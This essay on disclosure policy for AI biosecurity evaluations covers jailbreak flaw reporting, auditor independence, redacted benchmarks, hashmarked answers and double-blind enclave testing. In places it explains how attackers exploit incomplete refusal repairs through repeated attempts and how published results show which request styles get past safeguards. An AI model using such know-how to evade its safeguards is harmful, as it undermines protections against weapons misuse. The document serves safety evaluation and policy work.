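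That restraint was justified because the repair changed which requests the model refused but left its capabilities intact. A version without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test. If the early version gave a useful answer on 30 October, a transcript of that answer would have been just as useful to an attacker in December. Only the DNA companies could reduce that danger, by improving their checks, as some did after Microsoft's project.

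### How researchers disclose software flaws

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a software flaw privately, gives the company time to repair it, and then publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), contrasts this established system with the improvised way people report problems in AI.

The delay before publication is usually short. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a traditional limit of a few months. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) gives a maximum of 14 days for flaws reported to certain open-source security mailing lists. Without a deadline, a company could avoid publication by never repairing the flaw. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a serious weakness in October 2025 and received only an automatic reply.

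The Frontier Model Forum suggests something similar for biology. Under its tiered scheme, only the people responsible for handling a specific weakness in a model would know the details at first. Evaluators could share them more widely once the weakness was fixed, or after a set period such as 12 months. But in the same document, the Forum advises against publishing findings that point to an exploitable weakness "until fixed", with no time limit. It therefore isn't clear whether the public should ever learn the details of a weakness that a developer hasn't fixed after a year.

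Some contracts are much stricter than either rule. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders who find ways around their safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing even weaknesses the company has already fixed, unless it consents. Anthropic's newer programme for computer security requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing.

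Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the harmful answers and full prompts secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Withholding the answers is sensible, but withholding the full prompts even after the fix is more cautious than software researchers usually are.

### Why repairing a model is different

That caution is easiest to justify for open-weight models. When researchers publish a flaw in a banking app, its users have a reason to install the repair because they are potential victims. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model will keep the faulty copy, and the developer can't recall it, so *f* may stay close to zero however long the publisher waits. But a published route adds little for people who can retrain such a model to remove its refusals.

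Unlike most software companies, a company that runs a model on its own computers can repair it for every user at once. But other companies' models may have the same weakness. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) warns that flaws often transfer between similar systems, which makes disclosing them before a repair riskier.

Longpre and Appel propose a central organisation that would pass reports to every affected developer, set the delay before publication and consider requests for more time. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released a tool that does part of this by sending reports of AI weaknesses to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software repairs between companies since 1988. But if publication has to wait for every developer, the date depends on the slowest one. Secrecy agreements can also slow repairs, because researchers may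 not know whether they can warn a second company about a weakness they reported to the first.

A repair may also be incomplete in ways that are hard to detect, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt on different days, as SecureBio found with its refusal test. Suppose a repair cuts an attack route's success rate from 50% to 1%. A tester who tries the route 20 times will probably see no successes and may conclude that the repair worked, but someone who tries it 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer might notice the repeated attempts and block the account, but that safeguard is separate from the repair.

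Repairs also may not last. Between early October and early November 2026, one model's refusals of hazardous prompts on SecureBio's test fell from 88.5% to about 80%, so the share it let through nearly doubled. New models can also bring old weaknesses back. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it retests models against the successful attacks from earlier rounds. Yet its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, was less resistant to attack at first, and OpenAI had to adjust which requests the model refused. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this only partly solved the problem. An attack that was safe to publish one month could therefore work again a few months later.

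### How long to wait

OpenAI gave selected organisations access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than five months later. After twelve months, the repaired model may hardly matter, and the danger from an old attack route will depend mostly on whether it works on newer models. A publisher can check this by trying the route many times on each model people currently use.

A fixed date is still useful because it puts pressure on the developer, and the two rules could be combined. When the period ends, the publisher would release the route unless someone showed that it still worked on a widely used model. In that case, the publisher would wait another three months and test again. The organisation that Longpre and Appel propose could decide requests for an extension, so that developers didn't judge their own. For a weakness in a popular open-weight model, the extensions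 might never end, but the publisher could still report that the weakness existed and how the developer responded.

Waiting reduces the risk from the model's answers much less than the risk from the rest of the transcript. Dangerous instructions are still dangerous after 12 months, although publishing them adds less risk once they are easy to find elsewhere. A publisher could release the rest of the transcript on schedule and withhold the answers for much longer. Developers who want examples for training their safeguards might be able to use synthetic prompts instead.

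Releasing transcripts one at a time also brings back the aggregation problem. Suppose the magicians' society blocks thirty routes to its coin tricks and publishes each transcript after checking that the route no longer works. A reader who collects all thirty learns that testers kept succeeding with coins and may reasonably guess that there is a thirty-first route. Before publishing the next transcript, the society should ask testers to try new routes to the coin tricks as well as the one it has blocked.

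## What secrecy costs those who must check the results

Keeping test material private also withholds it from people who want to check a developer's safety claim. Suppose a company announces that its chatbot scored 45% on a private version of the pumpkin test and therefore poses no threat to the show. A rival grower can't tell whether a champion would have scored 90% or 40%, or whether the testers gave the chatbot its weather tool. The company could disclose both facts without publishing any of the test.

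### What a reader needs

To judge a claim like this, a reader needs to know what the test covered, how hard it was, how the testers scored it, how well experts did on it, and how fully the testers brought out the model's ability.

| What a reader needs | What a developer can give without the questions | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| What the test covered | The kind of threat, the number of questions and their format | Whether the questions call for recall or planning |
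| How hard it was | Scores of other models and of people | Whether the difficulty came from the subject or from bad wording |
| How the testers scored it | Who or what marked the answers, and how often markers agreed | Whether the official answers are right |
| How experts did | Who they were, how long they had and what they scored | Very little |
| How fully the testers brought out the model's ability | The model version, which filters were on, the tools and the number of attempts | Techniques that would also work for an attacker |

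Most of the information in the middle column can be published without revealing anything dangerous. In its report on GPT-5.5, for example, SecureBio gives the dates of its access, states that the biological content filter was off, and compares the model's scores with experts'.

A description of how a test's questions were written can also be enough to expose a weakness. ProtocolQA, part of a public set of biology tests, asks models to find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what the test measures. They could have made that criticism without seeing the questions. Discovering that the longest answer in WMDP is so often the right one, however, required both the questions and the answer key.

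### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned these needs into a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups. The groups cover the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with people, and the interpretation of the results. At most 23 criteria can apply to one test, because some are alternatives. For example, a developer must either describe a human baseline or explain why there isn't one.

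Only one of the 28 criteria requires a question from the test, and a single example with its answer is enough. Several others concern the developer's reasoning. Readers should learn which results would have changed the developer's conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the interpretation.

In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details are too dangerous to publish. A developer can leave these out of its report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, sensitive details also go to a smaller group, but STREAM asks someone in that group to tell the public what they found.

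The standard measures only how well a test is reported, so a developer could meet every criterion by perfectly describing a useless test, though readers would then have a good chance of noticing that it was useless.

### Three developers' reports

In October 2025, three of the people who wrote STREAM applied it to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published that spring. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* describes the results.

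Across all the reports and tests, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met at least once, but no single test came close to that total. OpenAI's report on o3 did best on its version of ProtocolQA, at least partly meeting 11 of 20 applicable criteria. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 reached 11 of 23 on its best-described test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 5 of 19. None of the three printed an example question, fully described its elicitation or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

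Applying the criteria took judgement, and the people applying them had an interest in showing that their standard was useful. They usually had two analysts assess each test separately, and they invited the companies' safety teams to object before the results were final.

Some of the missing information could not have helped an attacker. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. When the analysts added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly about the same on the other three.

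OpenAI's report on o3 omitted something subtler. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but a reader had no way of knowing how much that mattered. (SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.)

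The report on Claude Opus 4 contains the clearest case of a result that outsiders could not interpret. Anthropic used a private test called "Bioweapons knowledge questions", with 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them. Readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or plans, and a high score would mean something very different in each case. They also could not tell whether the instructions were precise or open-ended, or how detailed a good answer had to be.

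Knowing that the test has 33 questions is useful by itself, since it shows how rough any score must be. If the questions are a fair sample of the subject, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Publishing one example question, with the name of any pathogen removed, would have given readers much of the other information they need to check the results, while exposing only 3% of the test to contamination.

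These reports are now old, and the analysts' impression even then was that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### From a score to a risk

In June 2025, Ho and Berg looked more widely, at eight AI developers. They found ten biological risk evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. Criticism for missing details therefore falls mainly on the companies that publish something.

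They doubt that hazards explain all the gaps, because developers often omit details that seem harmless. Their example is the Anthropic trial in which people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic would have seen "significant additional risk" if people with the model scored five times as high, or 125%. This makes sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't state the range of possible scores, even though a terrorist would gain nothing from knowing it.

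By mid-2025, models had come close to the top score on most of the benchmarks that anyone could inspect. Like WMDP's publishers, Ho and Berg find a low score reassuring but a high one hard to interpret. They concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evaluations couldn't rule out the danger.

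More disclosure would therefore help readers judge a test, but it would not show them how much danger the model poses. SecureBio, which writes such tests, calls the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk an "open question" in its *2025 in Review* and makes it a key focus for 2026.

Turner's review, published as a preprint in August 2026, is mostly about this gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real risk. It grew out of a year of notes on benchmarks, trials with human volunteers, the screening of DNA orders and experiments in removing knowledge from models. Estimating risk from a score requires several of these kinds of evidence, and developers can publish much of it without releasing test questions. Active Site, for instance, could report how many beginners finished its laboratory tasks and leave out everything a model had told them.

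### An assessment with most of the evidence missing

When the non-profit evaluator METR studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, it had far better access than any reader of a model report. It was studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, rather than weapons, but the public was in the same position as with a private benchmark. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to interview its staff and review its internal data, which it supplied over about 11 weeks and which included scores for unreleased models, measures of training and forecasts for future models.

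METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

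METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

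METR's main public analysis combines scores from many benchmarks and gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Someone with only the public evidence could reasonably believe that Anthropic had hardly sped up at all. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on hidden evidence, was narrower, though METR said a figure close to 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. An outsider can't check whether the hidden evidence justifies the difference.

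The assessment does establish that competent outsiders examined the internal records and reached this view. It also gave the public information that was missing from Anthropic's own publications. In August, Anthropic had publicly said that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, according to Brinsa, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

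Redactions do much less damage when the conclusions don't depend on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. That statement let readers treat the published evidence as nearly all of the evidence that mattered.

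### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

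Developers may redact these publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but no official routinely inspects it. The attorney general, who enforces the law, would presumably have to ask for it in an investigation or lawsuit.

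The duty to justify redactions also covers less than it seems to. The law requires only summaries, so a developer can leave out its grading rules without redacting anything, and therefore without giving a reason. The 33-question test could appear in a Californian summary exactly as it did in Anthropic's report.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter law, the 2025 version of the RAISE Act. It would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them. State officials could have asked to see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Lawmakers rewrote the act in 2026, largely on California's model, and seem to have dropped the record-keeping requirement. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also broadly follows California's approach to redactions.

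The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives officials much more. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each new model that the safety chapter covers, signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a report with no redactions except those required by national security law. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Random samples are better evidence than an example chosen by the developer, because the developer can't pick the mildest question.

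The European public gets less than officials do. Developers publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require them to tell readers what they removed or why. A Californian reader should therefore learn that something was redacted, though perhaps no official has checked what it was. European officials can check what was removed, but readers there may not know that anything was. The two rules would work well together, and neither would require anyone to publish a benchmark.

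SB 53's redaction rule did not cover METR's assessment of Anthropic, because the rule applies only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law, and METR published the assessment itself. METR could tell readers about the redactions because its terms with Anthropic allowed it.

### Whether auditors can replace readers

Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore began giving a team of auditors from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

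Auditors with good access do find problems. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", which a reader with only the summary could hardly have noticed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It thought the report's evidence did not establish the conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with it on that evidence alone.

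An auditor might not check whether the secrecy was justified, however. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. By contrast, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the redactions as well as the argument. Readers need to know whether a review assessed the decision to withhold evidence.

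Readers also need to know who could have stopped a review from being published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company holds a veto, a favourable review is weaker evidence, because an unfavourable one might never have appeared. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

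So far, the company being assessed has usually chosen the auditor. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although Chan and Huamani note that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, licenses tests to AI developers. Neither arrangement shows that an auditor is biased, but an auditor that will need access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

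Choosing a lenient auditor can make an endorsement almost uninformative. Suppose half of all safety claims are sound, and two auditors each endorse 95% of the sound ones. The strict auditor also endorses 20% of the unsound claims, and the lenient one endorses 80%. A claim the strict auditor endorses then has an 83% chance of being sound, while one the lenient auditor endorses has a 54% chance, barely above the 50% before the audit. Readers who see only endorsements can't tell whether the auditor was strict or lenient.

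In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that auditors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can form their own view. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where she thinks auditors have no settled methods to apply. The argument for publishing is weaker for a virology test, because the evidence may include hazardous answers, but it still applies to sample sizes, baselines and grading methods.

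Other industries suggest ways to check auditors without publishing everything. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. In an experiment, economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

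No AI law described here requires evaluators to be assigned at random. Under the EU code, developers find their own external evaluators, although the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts to help. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should obtain the unredacted METR report, by subpoena if necessary. A regulator could go further and have a second team repeat a random selection of audits using the same confidential evidence. Publishing how often the second team disagreed with the original auditors would give readers some indication of the auditors' reliability without revealing any of the questions.

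## Whether a model can be tested without revealing the test

Much of the dispute over publication would disappear if people could run a test without reading it. Several methods aim for something like this, but they hide different parts of an evaluation. A method that hides the answer key, for example, may still reveal which topics the experts chose.

| Method | What it hides | What it leaves exposed |
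|---|---|---|
| Scrambled answers | The answer key | The questions and choice of topics, to everyone |
| Synthetic prompts | Secret examples and real users' conversations | The experts' criteria, to anyone with enough labelled prompts |
| Redaction | Names and technical details | The broad topics, the style of the prompts and the scores |
| Harmless stand-ins | The dangerous facts | Which skills the experts think matter |
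| Sealed testing | The questions from the developer, and the model from the evaluator | Whatever the two sides choose to report |

### Publishing questions with scrambled answers

Websites have a similar problem with passwords. A site must recognise the right password, but a stored list of passwords would be valuable to a thief. So sites typically store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

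Bricman applied this idea to answer keys in 2023 and called the result a hashmark. Making one takes four steps.

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they are confident about, hash their answers and return them.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, or on which the hashes disagree.
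4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and see whether it matches.

The auditor never sees a readable answer, and each expert knows only the answers they could have given anyway.

An attacker can hash one guess after another until one matches. Bricman slows this down by choosing a hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. The hash also includes the text of the question, so the attacker has to start again for each question. If the answer could be any of 100,000 chemicals, trying them all would take about 69 days on one core, but only 100 minutes on 1,000 rented cores.

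An AI model can save far more time than extra cores can. If the right answer is among a model's 20 best guesses, one core will find it in at most 20 minutes. Bricman acknowledges this but replies that such a model arguably contained some of the knowledge already. However, participants in Active Site's laboratory trial often couldn't tell which of their models' suggestions were wrong, and a matching hash would have shown them which were right. A hashmark therefore protects its answers least against people with good models, and the protection weakens as models improve.

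Hashing gives multiple-choice answers almost no protection. Trying all four options takes at most four minutes, so one core could recover the answers to all 1,273 of WMDP's biology questions in about three and a half days. Hashmark questions need obscure answers that the reader has to write out, and each answer must have one exact form, because "sulphur" and "sulfur" produce different hashes. The standard name of a chemical meets that requirement, but an explanation of why a loaf collapsed does not. Troubleshooting questions of that kind may test practical ability better.

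The slow function does make the answers less convenient for training. The gardening company that wanted to mark 2,000 answers from 20 chatbots would need 33 hours on one core instead of a few moments. An honest evaluator has to run the same function, but can mark a test of 1,000 questions in about a quarter of an hour on 64 cores.

Hashmarks also don't stop a developer from lying about its score. Bricman considers them useful only to people who sincerely want to know what their own models can do.

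Scrambling the answers leaves the questions readable, which is its main limitation for the aggregation problem. Readers can still see which topics the experts selected, and a question that combines two facts still reveals the connection between them. Bricman recognises that this could create an attention hazard, and that scrambling the answers might even encourage people to look for them.

One proposal is to hide the important questions among many less sensitive ones. But if only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90% and get every important one wrong. Bricman considers such an extreme case very unlikely, but even a milder version would make the score harder to interpret. Another proposal is to encrypt later questions so that only someone who answers the earlier ones can read them. This would hide most of the questions from a beginner. But it would also focus attention on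 the opening questions, and a model that failed one of them might never reach a later question it could answer.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

A government can also hide the questions by testing the model in its own secure setting. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, whose staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership's aim as finding ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments.

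The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign.

The agency couldn't share its classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of them from examples the agency supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the agency checked the results against the expected labels, and Anthropic made improvements before repeating the process.

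In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures reveal something about the unpublished test set. With no false alarms, every mistake must have been a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and got 3.8% of all prompts wrong, so the share of harmful prompts was about

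0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 73%.

In a set of about 300, that leaves roughly 80 benign prompts. Finding no false alarms among 80 is some evidence of a low false-alarm rate, but a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of benign conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. Even a much lower rate matters when harmful conversations are rare. If 10 in 100,000 conversations are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every nine or ten harmful conversations it catches.

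Real users were less predictable than the synthetic prompts. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them as harmless. In this case, reviewing the conversations together made each one seem less dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier still performed well overall, and it flagged deliberately concerning prompts from company testers who didn't know it was running.

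This arrangement kept the details of the threat within the government, gave Anthropic what it needed to build a defence, and gave the public three percentages. The agency also had the authority to decide whether the list as a whole was safe to share, an authority that private benchmark publishers lack.

### What synthetic prompts can give away

If experts' criteria determine which synthetic prompts count as harmful, a reader may be able to infer the criteria from the prompts, even though the prompts contain no real user's words and may contain no secrets.

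Suppose a bank turns its confidential list of fraud signs into 300 invented payments, each labelled suspicious or normal. A thief who reads them may notice that nearly all the suspicious ones are round sums sent to new recipients, and arrange to receive £497 through an account the victim has paid before. The normal payments also help the thief by showing how closely a payment can resemble fraud and still be labelled normal.

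The labels can carry enough information to reveal the bank's list. Specifying which of 50 possible signs are on it takes at most 50 bits, and 300 yes-or-no labels can hold up to 300. They usually hold fewer, since many of the examples will be redundant, but a publisher shouldn't assume that invented examples hide the rule used to label them.

Removing the labels would help, although a reader could guess many of them. The bank could also choose payments only loosely related to its list, but then the set would no longer show whether the fraud detector had learned the list. A test of expert criteria has to reflect those criteria, so even carefully invented examples may reveal some of them. Synthetic prompts are better at protecting the privacy of the people whose conversations they replace than at hiding the criteria.

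### Redacted benchmarks

Publishers can also release the original prompts with parts blacked out. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) presents 480 prompts that test whether models disclose dangerous biomedical information. The prompts come from 24 scenarios in six areas of risk. Each scenario appears in four styles of request, with five variants of each style.

The paper replaces the goal of each request, the research setting and the technical details with general labels in square brackets. It still shows the six areas, the structure of the four styles and a short description of every variant. It also gives the rate at which each of five named models provided detailed technical information, by area and by style. The overall rates ranged from 9.2% to 64.0%.

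This kind of redaction would suit a benchmark that tests knowledge, where the danger is mostly in the subject matter. BioDisclose tests whether people can persuade a model to disclose dangerous information, so the way they ask is sensitive too, and the redaction leaves much of it readable. The publishers have a reasonable defence, since earlier research had already described similar styles of asking and developers need to know where their safeguards fail. But attackers can also use the detailed results to choose which style to try first on each model.

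The details used to score answers to the scenarios are also sensitive. For each scenario, Zhu and colleagues defined five critical details that would make an answer substantially more useful, 120 in all. A full list would show what the designers think matters most. The public descriptions replace sensitive specifics with placeholders, but the people who checked the automatic scoring needed the definitions. Where a definition is too vague to apply, an outsider can recheck the arithmetic but not the judgements behind it.

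A blank hides a word better when more words could fill it. If 1,024 substances could fit a gap in a question, and each of ten surrounding details rules out half of those that remain, only one is left. A reviewer therefore has to consider what the rest of the sentence, and the other prompts about the same scenario, reveal about the missing word. In BioDisclose, 20 prompts share each scenario, and the record numbers show which ones belong together.

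To get the data, users must agree to terms of responsible use, which is a form of managed access.

### Harmless stand-ins

A stand-in task avoids the dangerous subject. Growers who didn't want to publish anything about giant pumpkins could test the chatbot on marrows, and Active Site used harmless laboratory work in its trial. A publisher can then release the full instructions, answers and transcripts with little risk. The choice of tasks still shows which skills the designers consider important, but knowing that growing cells is one of them doesn't help a beginner much.

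As with WMDP's proxy questions, a stand-in task that closely resembles the dangerous one gives a better measurement but also reveals more about it. A few vetted testers could measure how good a stand-in is by giving several models both the stand-in and a secret test of the real subject. They could then publish only how closely the two sets of scores agreed.

This agreement can break down when developers add safeguards, because a good safeguard treats dangerous and harmless subjects differently. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text had much less knowledge of dual-use biology than the unfiltered models but similar general knowledge, so a harmless test might have rated both equally highly. Stand-ins are therefore better for measuring underlying skill than for testing whether a safeguard works.

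### Testing inside a sealed computer

The remaining option is to use the real questions and control who sees them. Outsiders usually test a developer's model by sending prompts to the developer's computers, where staff could in principle read them. The developer can promise not to keep records. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that such promises and contracts have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential, but the evaluators have to trust the developer.

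Evaluators could keep their test secret by running the model on their own computers, but the developer would then have to trust them with the model's weights, the parameters that make it up. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. Evaluators' secrets have also received less attention than developers'. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) reviewed current and proposed methods for secure outside testing and found that they rarely considered the evaluator's privacy.

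A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer that even the owner isn't supposed to be able to look inside. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down. The chip also signs a hash of the enclave's software, using another key derived from secrets built into the chip. Both sides can check this signature before they send anything, so they know which program will handle their material.

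Two millionaires could use an enclave to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They would agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and each enter their own balance. The program would output who is richer and delete the figures.

Testing an AI model this way is harder because the code that runs the model and the code that marks its answers may also be secret, so neither side can inspect everything. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator could then approve code it can't read, knowing that the code can't leak the questions.

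*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial of the idea that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They put no real secrets at risk, because they ran GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on a public set of biology questions.

### The Gemini pilot

The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that audits AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave on Google's cloud service. AVERI used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks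 and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of the same model with its own private prompts.

The table shows what each party could see in AVERI's test. It draws on Trask and colleagues' report, OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

| | Model weights | Prompts | Model's answers | Results |
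|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | No | No | A confidential report from AVERI |
| AVERI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, since its staff graded the answers |
| The public | No | No | No | No score, only an account of the method |

The pilot did not fully meet its own design. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts that the team could neither inspect nor restrict to the approved list, because replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running, and outsiders could not rebuild one layer of that software to check it.

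These gaps matter because Google both developed the model being tested and owned the computers. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but AVERI still had to trust some of Google's code and services for that to be true. That took less trust than sending Google the prompts in readable form. An evaluator with more dangerous questions might reasonably insist on a different cloud provider and on code it could check.

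Trask and colleagues say that encryption added less than 5% to the computing required, and that legal agreements and code review took more effort. But the model was small enough to run on a single AI processor, while the largest models would need many, with encrypted connections between them. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. Standard contracts and software could make later tests much easier to arrange.

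### What a sealed test leaves unchecked

Sealed testing can protect more layers of an evaluation, including the choice of topics, than the other methods can. But the evaluator then holds both the secret questions and the model's answers. If any answers are dangerous, the evaluator has to store them securely, and the developer may need some of them to fix the model. AVERI gave Google a report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. A more detailed report would help the developer more but also reveal more of the test.

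The developer also can't challenge the questions. Google could use only the report to judge whether a prompt was badly worded or AVERI had marked an answer too harshly. The public couldn't see the model's results.

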